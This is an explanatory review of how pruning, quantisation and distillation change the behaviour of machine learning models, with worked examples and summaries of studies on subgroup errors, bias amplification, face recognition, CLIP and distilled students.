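# How compressing machine learning models affects explanations, fairness and behaviour under distribution shift

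## Pruning, quantisation and distillation, and what is measured afterwards

Model compression is any change to a machine learning model that makes it smaller or reduces the computing resources it needs, while trying to keep its accuracy. Most such models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. Training sets the weights. The numbers passing through the network are called activations, and they differ from one input to the next. Compression deletes some of the weights (pruning), stores them at lower precision (quantisation), or trains a smaller network to imitate the large one (distillation). The original model is the full-size, full-precision model before compression.

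Engineers usually judge a compressed model by its average accuracy on a test set, and by that measure compression often seems to do almost no harm. But average accuracy doesn't show which people get the wrong answers, how the model behaves on unfamiliar data, or whether it still reaches its answers in the same way, so each of these has to be measured separately.

### Why compress at all

The most obvious reason to compress a model is to save memory. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects public measurements of mid-sized language models, including one with 14 billion weights that takes about 28 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 10 GB at 4 bits, which is small enough for a single consumer graphics card.

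The gain in speed depends more on how the model is used. To produce each new token (a word or piece of a word) for a single user, the chip has to fetch every weight from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Four-bit weights cut the bytes to fetch to a quarter, but the 14-billion-weight model ran at most 2.12 times faster because other parts of the work do not shrink. When 256 requests are processed in one batch, a single fetch serves all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Under those conditions, a 12-billion-weight model ran only 2% faster.

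Energy use also matters on phones and other small devices. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) note in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* that multiplication, addition and data transfer use most of a network's energy. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory use by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, explain that large networks are trained and then compressed because networks that started out small had not matched their accuracy. Large networks have more capacity than they need. Gholami, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference*, point out that many very different settings of the weights fit the same task about equally well, so a quantised network can have very different weights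 from the original and still score well. Similar scores are therefore poor evidence that the two networks behave alike.

### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, so they contribute nothing to its output. In *Integrating Fairness and Model Pruning Through Bi-level Optimization*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) represent this with a mask m, which has a one for each weight to keep and a zero for each weight to drop. The pruned network uses the weights m ⊙ θ, the mask multiplied entry by entry with the original weights θ. Sparsity is the share of zeros in the mask, 1 − ‖m‖₀/d, where d is the number of weights and ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones.

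The simplest rule for choosing the mask is to drop the weights with the smallest magnitude. If the four weights feeding one output are (0.70, −0.33, 0.04, 0.12), pruning to 50% sparsity sets 0.04 and 0.12 to zero, which leaves (0.70, −0.33, 0, 0). Engineers can prune in a single step, often with some further training afterwards, or in many small steps, retraining in between so that the remaining weights adjust.

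How much pruning speeds up a model depends partly on where the zeros fall. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. It can reach high sparsity with little loss of accuracy, but scattered zeros do little to speed up computation on ordinary chips. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels or layers, leaving a smaller dense network that standard hardware runs faster. According to Gholami and colleagues, aggressive structured pruning often causes a significant loss of accuracy. A compromise called 2:4 sparsity keeps at most two weights in every block of four, a pattern that some graphics processors can exploit. The pruned example above fits this pattern.

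### Quantisation

Quantisation keeps all the weights but rounds them to a coarse grid. The usual symmetric quantiser, in the form that Nagel and colleagues give for signed numbers, is

q(x) = s · clamp( round(x/s), −2^(b−1), 2^(b−1) − 1 )

where b is the number of bits and s the step between neighbouring grid points. The clamp pulls anything beyond the ends of the grid back to the nearest end. With 4 bits the integers run from −8 to 7. A common choice of step divides the largest weight, ignoring its sign, by the largest positive integer, which in the example gives s = 0.70/7 = 0.1. Dividing the four weights by 0.1 gives 7, −3.3, 0.4 and 1.2. Rounding gives 7, −3, 0 and 1, and multiplying back gives (0.7, −0.3, 0, 0.1).

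The table below shows how each method affects the output of a calculation. The third column gives the output when all four inputs equal 1, and the last column gives the output when only the third and fourth inputs are active.

| Version | Weights | Output for (1, 1, 1, 1) | Output for (0, 0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.70, −0.33, 0.04, 0.12) | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Pruned to 50% | (0.70, −0.33, 0, 0) | 0.37 | 0 |
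| Quantised to 4 bits | (0.7, −0.3, 0, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Pruning removes all of the signal from an input that relies on the small weights, and quantisation removes part of it. Neither method removes any signal from an input that relies only on the first weight.

Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, here 0.05. Clipping an outlier can cause a much larger error. Suppose a fifth weight of 1.4 shares the grid. With the old step, the clamp cuts it to 0.7, an error as large as the biggest of the other weights. Doubling the step to 0.2 represents 1.4 exactly, but then −0.33 becomes −0.4 and 0.12 becomes 0.2. A larger step reduces clipping error but generally increases rounding error. Software limits these errors by giving each small group of weights, often 128 of them, its own step.

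Activations are harder to round than weights. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024) cites outliers up to 100 times the average. Many systems therefore keep activations at higher precision than weights. The notation WxAy means x bits for weights and y bits for activations. In W4A16, the chip expands the 4-bit weights to 16 bits just before multiplying, so this format reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic. In W8A8, the weights, activations and multiplication are all 8-bit.

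Post-training quantisation (PTQ) rounds the numbers in a trained model, using little or no data and no retraining. Quantisation-aware training (QAT) includes the rounding while the model is trained or fine-tuned, so that the weights settle at values where rounding harms the training objective least. QAT needs training data, usually labelled, and far more computing time than PTQ, so engineers mostly use it when they want very few bits per number.

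### Calibration data

Most of the better methods for compressing a finished language model run a small sample of text through it first. Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, describe the usual practice: 128 unlabelled passages of 2,048 tokens each, which researchers draw at random from web text or from the model's own training data. The sample shows which activations each layer normally receives. The method then looks for compressed weights Ŵ that keep the layer's output close to what it was, by minimising

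‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W is the layer's original weights and X its inputs on the sample. Pruning and quantisation differ only in which Ŵ they allow.

Wanda, a popular pruning method for language models, scores each weight by its size times the typical strength of the input it multiplies, so the calibration text affects which weights are kept. Suppose that the third input in the four-weight example is ten times as strong as the others on that text. The scores are then 0.70, 0.33, 0.40 and 0.12, and Wanda keeps the first and third weights, where magnitude pruning would keep the first and second. If the calibration text had rarely activated the third input, Wanda would have removed the third weight. The objective does not protect behaviour that the calibration text does not exercise, which should worry anyone whose users write in a language or dialect that is rare on the web.

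### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. An ordinary label for a photograph says "lynx" and nothing more. The teacher's output might be 75% lynx, 24% cat and 1% lorry, which also carries the information that lynxes look like cats. Training pushes the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Often the engineers first soften both by dividing the raw scores z by a temperature T above 1:

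p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A higher temperature T flattens the distribution and gives unlikely answers more influence on the student. A student trained only to match the teacher's outputs also learns the teacher's mistakes.

A student that starts as a fresh network has no weights that correspond to the teacher's, so researchers can find what it has lost only by comparing the two networks' behaviour. For large language models, training a student from scratch is often too expensive. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) describes the common workaround, which is to prune the original model and then distil the original into the pruned version. Engineers also quantise distilled models. Many compressed models in use have therefore gone through more than one method, and a change in their behaviour can be hard to attribute to any one of them.

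### Measuring who gets the errors

Hooker and colleagues found that a compressed model's average score can stay nearly unchanged even when errors are concentrated on a few classes and images. Researchers therefore break the score down by subgroup, meaning the people or examples that share an attribute such as an age band or skin tone. Subgroup error is the share of a subgroup's members that the model gets wrong. For yes-or-no predictions, the false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the model labels positive, and the false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that it labels negative.

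These invented figures for a screening model show how far the measures can diverge.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Truly positive | 40 | 20 |
| Positives the model finds | 36 | 15 |
| False alarms | 6 | 4 |
| Error rate | 10% | 9% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| Share labelled positive | 42% | 19% |

By overall error group B does slightly better, yet the model misses a quarter of its positive cases.

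Two summary measures recur in the literature. *Common fairness metrics*, from the guide to the widely used software library Fairlearn, defines the demographic parity difference as the gap between the highest and lowest share of people labelled positive across groups, here 0.42 − 0.19 = 0.23. The equalised odds difference is the larger of the gaps in true positive rates (0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15) and false positive rates (0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05), so here it is 0.15. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equalised odds as the requirement that, among people with the same true outcome, the prediction should not depend on the group. A perfect classifier always meets this requirement, but here it would label 40% of group A and 20% of group B positive, a demographic parity difference of 0.20. A weakness of equalised odds is that it takes the recorded outcomes as the truth.

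These measures each describe a single model, but assessing the effect of compression requires comparing two. Suppose compression raises group A's error rate from 2% to 4% and group B's from 20% to 24%. B's error rate rises more in absolute terms (4 percentage points against 2), but A's rises more in relative terms (100% against 20%). Both descriptions are correct, so reporting only one affects which group looks worse off. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi et al., 2020), for instance, reports relative changes. It is safest for readers to look for the starting rates.

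Dai and colleagues distinguish two further quantities that are easily confused: the accuracy gap between groups in the compressed model, and the difference in how much accuracy each group lost. If accuracy falls from 95% to 88% in one group and from 85% to 84% in another, the gap between the groups shrinks from 10 points to 4. The compressed model looks fairer by the first measure, but the first group lost seven times as much accuracy as the second.

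Theoretical work mostly uses the loss, the quantity that training minimises, which also depends on how confident the model was in a wrong answer. A subgroup's excess loss is the rise in its average loss that compression causes. A more detailed measure is the number of flips, which are individual answers that change after compression. If 50 answers in 1,000 go from right to wrong and 50 others go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 100 answers have flipped.

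### Data unlike the training data

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Three kinds matter here. The first is corruption, where blur, noise or fog lowers the quality of the inputs without changing their subject matter. Researchers often test for this with ImageNet-C, a set of algorithmically degraded photographs. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe the other two kinds in *WILDS*, a collection of test sets for shifts that occur in practice. One is a new domain, such as a hospital that supplied no training images. The other is a change in the proportions of groups that all appear in the training data. Koh and colleagues warn that a model robust to one kind of shift may not be robust to another.

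When compression harms one group more than others, overall accuracy can fall further in deployment than on the test set if that group is more common there. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on a majority group and 75% on a minority group, and compression lowers only the second figure, to 65%. On a test set with 10% minority cases, overall accuracy falls from 93% to 92%, a drop few engineers would worry about. In a clinic where half the patients belong to that group, it falls from 85% to 80%.

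### Two questions about explanations

An attribution map is a picture or list that scores how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. It might highlight a patch of lung on a chest X-ray, or rank income above age for a loan application. Language models can also produce a self-explanation, which is an account in words of their own answer. After compression, either kind of explanation can be checked for whether it is faithful to the compressed model, meaning that it reflects what drove the output, and whether it agrees with the explanation for the original model.

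The four-weight example shows that two explanations can each be faithful to their own model and still disagree. In a model this simple, each input's contribution is exactly its value times its weight. For the input (1, 1, 3, −1), the original's contributions are 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and −0.12, and the pruned version's are 0.70, −0.33, 0 and 0. Both lists are perfectly faithful and add up to the same prediction, 0.37, but they disagree about whether the last two inputs played any part. Conversely, if someone used the original's list to explain the pruned model, the explanations would agree perfectly, but the list would describe the pruned model incorrectly.

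Low agreement between the explanations for the original and compressed models may mean that the compressed model relies on different evidence, so it does not prove that the explanation method has failed. A doctor or regulator who approved the original partly because of its explanations still has to review the compressed model.

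## Which images and which people compressed vision models get wrong

Research on who is affected by compression errors largely began with a study that Hooker and colleagues released in 2019 and revised in 2021. They tested whether an image classifier loses accuracy evenly when it is pruned or quantised. They trained 30 networks for every setting and compared the sets, rather than comparing one compressed network with one original, because two networks that start training from different random weights disagree about some images even without compression.

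### Classes that shift

Their largest experiment used ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They gradually pruned the smallest-magnitude weights during training until 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of all weights were zero. For quantisation, they rounded the numbers in trained 32-bit networks to 16-bit floating-point numbers (float16) or, by two methods, to 8-bit integers (int8).

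For each class, they subtracted a network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class, so a class whose accuracy falls as much as overall accuracy shows no change. They compared these differences between the 30 compressed networks and the 30 originals using Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than the variation between runs would explain. A class counted as shifted if the p-value was 0.05 or less. The last column of the table counts the images whose most common predicted label changed.

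| Version | Accuracy | Shifted classes (of 1,000) | Images with a changed label (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| float16 | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| int8, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| int8, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

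At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by about four points and 637 classes shifted. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

With 1,000 tests at the 0.05 level, about 50 classes would appear to shift even if compression did nothing. Rounding to float16, which barely changes a network, gives a similar count of 58, and pruning to 30% sparsity gives 68. At 50% sparsity the count is over three times the chance level, and chance explains very little of the count at 90%. The int8 counts are also above chance, but only by about 70 to 95 classes.

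Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation does less uneven harm than pruning, but this depends on how one matches the two. Pruning would have to remove at least 75% of the weights to match int8's fourfold saving in memory. The nearest setting, 70% sparsity, shifts 372 classes, while fixed-point int8 shifts 119, so int8 clearly shifts fewer classes for a given saving in memory. But 30% pruning has the same average accuracy as fixed-point int8, 76.46%, and shifts only 68 classes. The counts also don't measure how far each class moved, and with 30 networks on each side, even a small shift can be statistically significant.

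The result was much weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. One class shifted at 30% and 50% sparsity, none at 70% and two at 90%. Ten independent tests would produce two or more shifts by chance about 9% of the time. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the pruned network still had enough weights for such an easy task. That is plausible, but these counts can't confirm it.

### Images whose label changes

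The images in the last column of the table are compression-identified examples, meaning that the label the compressed networks predict most often differs from the one the original networks predict most often. Finding them doesn't require correct labels, so an engineer can look for them in unlabelled data.

The images whose predicted labels change under pruning are hard even for the original networks. Those networks correctly classified 39.81% of the images identified at 90% sparsity and 26.21% of those identified at 30% sparsity, compared with 81.20% of the images not identified at 90% sparsity. Mild pruning mostly changes the labels of images that the original networks already got wrong, while heavier pruning also changes the labels of somewhat easier images.

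Hooker and colleagues trained a separate set of networks for each compression method, so some labels change simply because the networks differ. Float16 rounding does almost nothing by itself, yet 2,019 labels changed in the float16 networks, about 4% of the test set. Int8 produced 2,093 or 2,193 changes, and 30% pruning produced fewer than float16. The counts rise well above the float16 level only at 70% and 90% sparsity, by roughly 1,000 and 3,100 images. Someone using a list of changed labels to find images that int8 had harmed would therefore probably be looking mostly at images that change label whenever the networks are retrained.

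To see what the examples had in common, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to look at 1,230 images, a mixture of compression-identified examples and others. The volunteers did not know which were which.

| What the volunteers saw | Compression-identified examples | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Needs a fine distinction between similar classes | 43.55% | 8.90% |
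| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Corrupted image, such as blur or overlaid text | 13.72% | 14.37% |

Some of the apparent harm therefore comes from faults in the test. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, a network that changes its answer from one to the other can lose a mark without making a real mistake. Errors on fine distinctions are more worrying, because telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab is a real skill, and images that require such distinctions are almost five times as common among the examples. But the volunteers did not see a comparison set of images on which two groups of unpruned networks disagree, and those images might well look similar.

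### Hair colour in CelebA

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker and colleagues turned from classes of object to groups of people. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels. CelebA's only label for sex is "Male", so "women" here means everyone without that label. Blond women make up 14% of the training photographs and blond men 0.85%.

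Pruning to 95% sparsity lowered average accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but Hooker and colleagues report that compression consistently amplified the unequal treatment of under-represented groups. Their leading example is the false positive rate, the share of people without blond hair whom the network labels blond. It rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women. These are relative changes, and the absolute rates in the paper's appendix give a different impression. The table shows each rate before and after pruning to 95%, with the change in percentage points.

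| Group | Error rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.37% → 2.95% (+0.58) | 0.93% → 1.39% (+0.46) | 62.65% → 67.92% (+5.27) |
| Women | 7.15% → 8.92% (+1.77) | 4.12% → 4.39% (+0.27) | 19.09% → 26.78% (+7.69) |
| Younger people | 5.17% → 6.23% (+1.06) | 2.59% → 2.67% (+0.08) | 21.35% → 28.57% (+7.22) |
| Older people | 5.73% → 7.78% (+2.05) | 3.18% → 4.32% (+1.14) | 24.47% → 33.13% (+8.66) |
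| Younger men | 2.28% → 2.47% (+0.19) | 0.81% → 0.86% (+0.05) | 60.45% → 66.02% (+5.57) |
| Older men | 2.50% → 3.73% (+1.23) | 1.12% → 2.25% (+1.13) | 66.87% → 71.53% (+4.66) |

Men's false positives rose by almost half, or about 46 extra mistakes per 10,000 men who are not blond. Overall error rose by nearly the same proportion for both sexes, 24.49% for men and 24.67% for women, but the increase in percentage points was about three times as large for women.

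Hooker and colleagues' link between the rise in men's false positives and the scarcity of blond men in the training data is also questionable, because only men who are not blond can be false positives. These men make up 41% of the training photographs, according to the group counts in Lee and Lee (2023), *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*. A network that relied more on the shortcut "men are not blond" would also produce fewer of these false positives, not more.

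Blond men are the scarce group, and the relevant error for them is the false negative. Whether pruning harmed blond men or blond women more depends on the measure. The false negative rate rose by 5.27 percentage points for blond men and 7.69 for blond women, but as a share of the people the original model had correctly identified, the loss was 14% for blond men and 10% for blond women. The original model already missed 63% of blond men, far more than pruning added.

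The result for age is stronger, because older people's rates rose more than younger people's on all three measures, in both relative and absolute terms. Older men's false positive rate doubled while younger men's barely changed, so older men account for nearly all of the increase among men. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than its headline: very heavy pruning of this network harmed older people more, and its effect by sex had no consistent direction.

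The CelebA counts of compression-identified examples are best not relied on, because the figures reported with them are inconsistent. At 90% sparsity, the 2019 study reports 3,229 such examples, or 16.17% of the test set, with accuracy of 50.41% on these and 94.10% on all images. But a network that is right only half the time on 16% of the images can't exceed about 92% accuracy overall, even if it gets every other image right.

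The 2020 study also proposes a graded version of the idea, which ranks every image by how much the distribution of its predicted labels changed between the two sets of networks. Images with attributes that were rare in the training data were overrepresented near the top of this ranking. The ranking could therefore help an auditor who has no group labels and can inspect only a few images.

### How much pruning it takes

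Sparsity of 95% is extreme, and later work suggests that good pruning can reach high sparsity before group differences grow. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CelebA at sparsities from 80% to 99.5%, with five runs per setting. They trained joint networks to predict all 40 attributes and separate networks for each of seven attributes. The joint networks averaged 90.4% accuracy before pruning and 91.5% at 99% sparsity, so pruning, if anything, improved accuracy.

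Their main measure is bias amplification. For an attribute associated with a particular group, it is that group's share of the people whom the model labels as having the attribute, minus the group's share of the people who really have it. If women are 85% of the people whom the model labels as wearing earrings but 80% of those who really wear them, bias amplification is 0.05. A positive figure suggests that the model uses group membership as a stand-in for the attribute.

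In the joint networks, bias amplification changed little up to 90% sparsity, rose slightly between 90% and 95%, and rose more clearly beyond that. Iofinova and colleagues found very similar results for the larger ResNet-50. The compact MobileNet showed the same pattern at slightly lower sparsities, as expected for a network with fewer spare parameters.

Iofinova and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Hooker and colleagues' 2020 study to better pruning and longer training. Hooker and colleagues pruned each layer separately. Iofinova and colleagues ranked the weights of the whole network together, so more weights could be removed from layers that needed fewer. Training length is a less convincing explanation for networks that predict a single attribute, because both studies trained these for a similar time. The 2020 study used 10,000 batches of 256 photographs,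 or about 16 passes through the training set, and Iofinova and colleagues used 20 passes. They used 100 for networks that predict attributes jointly.

The choice of measure matters at least as much. If the test photographs contain the same mix of groups as the training photographs, the error rates in the CelebA table imply that women make up about 95.0% of the people whom the original network labels blond and 93.5% of those whom the pruned network labels blond, compared with a true share of 94.3%. By this measure, pruning did not make the network more stereotyped, even though it raised the error rate of every group in the table. A study can therefore find no extra bias amplification even when pruning harms a group.

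Networks trained on a single attribute showed little change in bias as sparsity rose, but only because they were already badly biased before pruning. For the attribute "Oval Face", bias amplification by sex was 0.15 in the unpruned network trained on that attribute alone and 0.04 in the unpruned network trained on all 40. Iofinova and colleagues suggest that predicting many attributes forces a network to learn more varied features, and that extreme pruning removes this advantage. Reports that pruning did not increase bias should therefore include the unpruned network's bias.

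The joint networks became less certain as they became sparser. At 99.5% sparsity, the share of predictions with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 was roughly double that of the original networks. This was partly an improvement, because the originals were overconfident, and the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy shrank from 0.054 to 0.013. But the pruned networks predicted the rarer value of each attribute 81% as often as it actually occurred, compared with 90% for the originals. It also became easier to guess a network's prediction for one attribute from its predictions for the others.

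Engineers can predict much of this before pruning. Bias amplification in the original model explained about 73% of the variation in bias amplification between attributes at the highest sparsities. The compression-identified examples were also heavily concentrated among the original model's low-confidence predictions. Iofinova and colleagues therefore replaced the 5% of predictions with the lowest confidence in the original model with human labels, which cut average bias amplification at 99.5% sparsity by 23%. Replacing 10% cut it by 35%. A simpler fix was to adjust the probability threshold for predicting that an attribute is present, so that the network predicts each attribute about as often as it occurs. This uses no information about groups, yet it almost removed bias amplification at sparsities up to 90%.

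### Rare classes, complex classes and single people

In *Prune Responsibly*, Paganini (2020) studied 120,906 networks to find which kinds of class pruning harms most. The networks covered four designs, eight datasets of small images and seven pruning methods. Each went through 20 rounds of pruning, and each round removed a fifth of the remaining weights.

Paganini fitted a regression to predict a class's accuracy after pruning from its accuracy before pruning, its share of the training images, its complexity, the sparsity, the network design, the data set and the pruning method. Classes that had fewer training images or were more complex had lower accuracy after pruning, even among classes that started at the same accuracy. The regression accounted for about 75% of the variation in accuracy after pruning.

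Both effects were highly significant, but the nearly one million class results are far from independent because they come from repeated measurements of the same small set of classes. The measure of complexity is also crude, as it reflects only how varied the pixel values in an image are. The direction of the effects is therefore more believable than their apparent precision. Their mechanism involves the gradients and curvature of each group's loss.

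Paganini also shows that group averages can hide large losses in accuracy for individual people. QMNIST is a set of handwritten digits that records who wrote each one. Some writers were high-school students and others worked for the US standards agency NIST. Pruning a small network to about 98.6% sparsity cut average accuracy from about 97% to 78%, and accuracy fell by similar amounts for the groups of writers. But accuracy on writer 469's digits fell from 100% to 47.7%. Accuracy tended to fall more for writers whose digits tilted more, which suggests that the pruned network had become worse at recognising tilted digits.

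This is an extreme case, picked from many writers after average accuracy had fallen 19 points, and each person contributed only 34 to 134 digits. Nobody would deploy such a network, but it does show that groups can lose the same accuracy on average even when some people within them lose far more than others.

### Quantised face recognition

Int8 had only small effects in the ImageNet experiment, but fewer bits can do more damage. In *Compressed Models Decompress Race Biases*, Neto, Caldeira and colleagues (2023) quantised face-recognition networks to 8 and 6 bits, using either real photographs or synthetic faces from an image generator in the quantisation process. They tested whether the networks could tell if two photographs showed the same person, on a test set of faces labelled African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian.

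The table gives results for two of the networks. In every row, Caucasian faces had the highest accuracy and Asian faces the lowest. The spread is the standard deviation of the four groups' accuracies, and the error ratio is the worst group's error rate divided by the best group's.

| Network | Bits and images used | Caucasian | Asian | Spread | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32 | 99.00% | 97.62% | 0.57 | 2.38 |
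| ResNet-50 | 8, real | 99.07% | 97.65% | 0.60 | 2.53 |
| ResNet-50 | 6, real | 98.32% | 94.55% | 1.56 | 3.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 6, synthetic | 97.95% | 94.97% | 1.23 | 2.45 |
| ResNet-100 | 32 | 99.65% | 98.50% | 0.48 | 4.29 |
| ResNet-100 | 8, real | 99.57% | 98.15% | 0.58 | 4.30 |
| ResNet-100 | 6, real | 95.27% | 90.32% | 2.12 | 2.05 |
| ResNet-100 | 6, synthetic | 95.93% | 91.92% | 1.75 | 1.99 |

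Quantising to 8 bits made little difference. At 6 bits with real photographs, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 0.68 points on Caucasian faces and 3.07 points on Asian faces. Both measures of unfairness also rose: the spread between groups and the error ratio. ResNet-100's error rate rose from 0.35% to 4.73% on Caucasian faces and from 1.50% to 9.68% on Asian faces. The spread more than quadrupled, but the error ratio halved. Judging by the ratio alone, one would conclude that 6-bit quantisation had made the system fairer, even though its accuracy on Asian faces fell by more than eight points.

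Synthetic faces usually gave better results. The clearest case is a ResNet-34 trained on photographs balanced by ethnicity. Compressing it to 6 bits with those same photographs lowered its accuracy on African faces from 93.37% to 82.80%, while using synthetic faces lowered it only to 91.13%. Better balance can't be the reason, because Neto and colleagues estimate that about 62% of the synthetic faces were Caucasian. They suggest that variety may help, since the synthetic set contained many faces that the network had not seen. For ResNet-50 at 8 bits, however, synthetic faces slightly increased the spread. The tables give only one result per configuration, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

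### Quantised models that match images with text

In *You Never Know*, Slyman, Kanneganti and colleagues (2024) found no consistent effect. They quantised eight versions of CLIP in three ways, two using 8 bits and one using 4 bits. CLIP models score how well a picture matches a piece of text, and can classify a photograph by choosing the best-matching description.

Slyman and colleagues ran two bias tests on the eight models before and after each kind of quantisation. One measured whether the models recognised people's occupations and activities equally well across perceived gender, skin tone and age. The other measured whether searches for faces returned some groups more often than their share of the collection would predict. Some models became more biased and others less, with no consistent trend.

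Slyman and colleagues report 66 such comparisons in their results tables. Three have p-values below 0.05, and about 3.3 would be expected by chance alone. The researchers note that the few significant results would probably disappear after a correction for multiple testing.

But each comparison covers only eight models, and some of the uncertainty ranges are wide. For one of the 8-bit methods, the range for the change in the largest gap between middle-aged and older people is −0.14 to +0.24. The study is good evidence against a general rule that quantisation makes CLIP more biased, but it doesn't show that any particular quantised model is safe. Because the direction of the change varies, a team can't rely on someone else's test of a different version.

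### Distillation

Comparing a distilled student with its teacher mixes two effects, because the student is both smaller and trained differently. Isolating the effect of distillation requires comparing it with an undistilled student, a network of the same size trained only on the ordinary labels.

*What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) compared a distilled ResNet-18 student on ImageNet with its ResNet-50 teacher and with the same student trained without distillation. It used five networks per setting and the same kind of class-by-class test as Hooker and colleagues. At temperature 2, the distilled student differed significantly from its teacher on 314 classes and from the undistilled student on 77. At temperature 10, it differed from its teacher on 86 classes and from the undistilled student on 408. About 50 classes would differ by chance in each comparison. As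 the temperature rises, the student's pattern of strong and weak classes becomes more like the teacher's.

Distillation can make a small network fairer if the teacher is fairer than the small network would be by itself. In an experiment on recognising smiles in CelebA, the equalised odds difference between younger and older people was 4.69 points for the teacher and 6.11 for the undistilled student. Distillation at temperature 10 reduced the student's difference to 4.98. It also reduced the student's demographic parity difference to 8.86, below the teacher's 9.41. The trend no longer held at temperatures of 20 and above, because the teacher's softened outputs become almost uniform and carry little information.

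Distillation can lower accuracy on the hardest classes even when it raises overall accuracy. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) measured the average accuracy of a network's ten worst ImageNet classes. When a 34-layer network taught another of the same size, distillation raised overall accuracy by 0.42 percentage points over an undistilled student but lowered the worst-ten average by 2.60. With an 18-layer student, the changes were +0.15 and −3.60. Ten classes contain only 500 test images, so 2.60 points is about 13 images, but the worst-ten average fell in all six pairings of teacher and student.

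Distillation did not have this effect on the easier CIFAR-100, where it improved the worst class by 3.33 points. When Lukasik and colleagues made some of the classes rare, the worst class lost 1.46 points. They trace the harm to classes on which the teacher is confidently wrong, because the student copies those mistakes. Rarity alone was not enough to cause harm, since the worst class still improved on a version of CIFAR-10 with rare classes.

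A student distilled from a fair teacher is not necessarily fair. Lee and Lee trained a teacher to classify hair colour in CelebA, specifically to do well on its worst group. It scored 90.7% on that group and 92.9% on average. They then distilled it in two ways and compared the students with one trained without a teacher.

| Network | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 92.9% | 90.7% |
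| Student, half teacher and half ordinary labels | 95.6% | 62.0% |
| Student, teacher's outputs only | 93.7% | 84.4% |
| Undistilled student | 95.9% | 44.1% |

Training the student on the usual mixture of teacher outputs and labels raised average accuracy by 2.7 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 29 points. The student would look better than its teacher on average accuracy alone. Worst-group accuracy probably fell because the ordinary labels bring back the link between hair colour and sex that the teacher had learned to ignore. Still, both distilled students were far more accurate on the worst group than the undistilled one.

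*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) extended this to eight ways of training a model not to rely on misleading cues, using two image and two text data sets. On average, the teacher and student differed by 5.1 points on ordinary test data and 7.3 on the hard cases, which for images meant the worst group. The distilled and undistilled students differed by only 0.7 points on the hard cases. Most of the loss seems to come from the student's small size, and distillation mainly fails to make up for it. Larger teachers did not reliably help, and students learned best from teachers close to their own size.

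The direction of the effect can also vary within a single student. In a test on census records in *Teacher's pet*, distillation raised average accuracy by 3.10 points but lowered it by 5.94 points for Asian men and 2.38 points for Black women. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) used the same census data and found that the equalised odds difference narrowed by sex, from 0.093 in the teacher to 0.080 in the student, but widened by race, from 0.431 to 0.490. The figures for race could easily be unstable, because a group needed only 20 people in the test set to be included.

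*Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) compares pruning, quantisation and distillation in speech recognition. It measures how much longer some groups of speakers would have to spend correcting errors in automatic captions. Pruning a large model to 50% sparsity with Wanda more than doubled the gap between Black and Asian speakers. Four-bit quantisation of the same model produced a statistically significant change for only one accent group, speakers from England, whose error rate rose by 0.73 points. Distillation narrowed the gaps between accents, with one exception when speakers were grouped by ethnicity.

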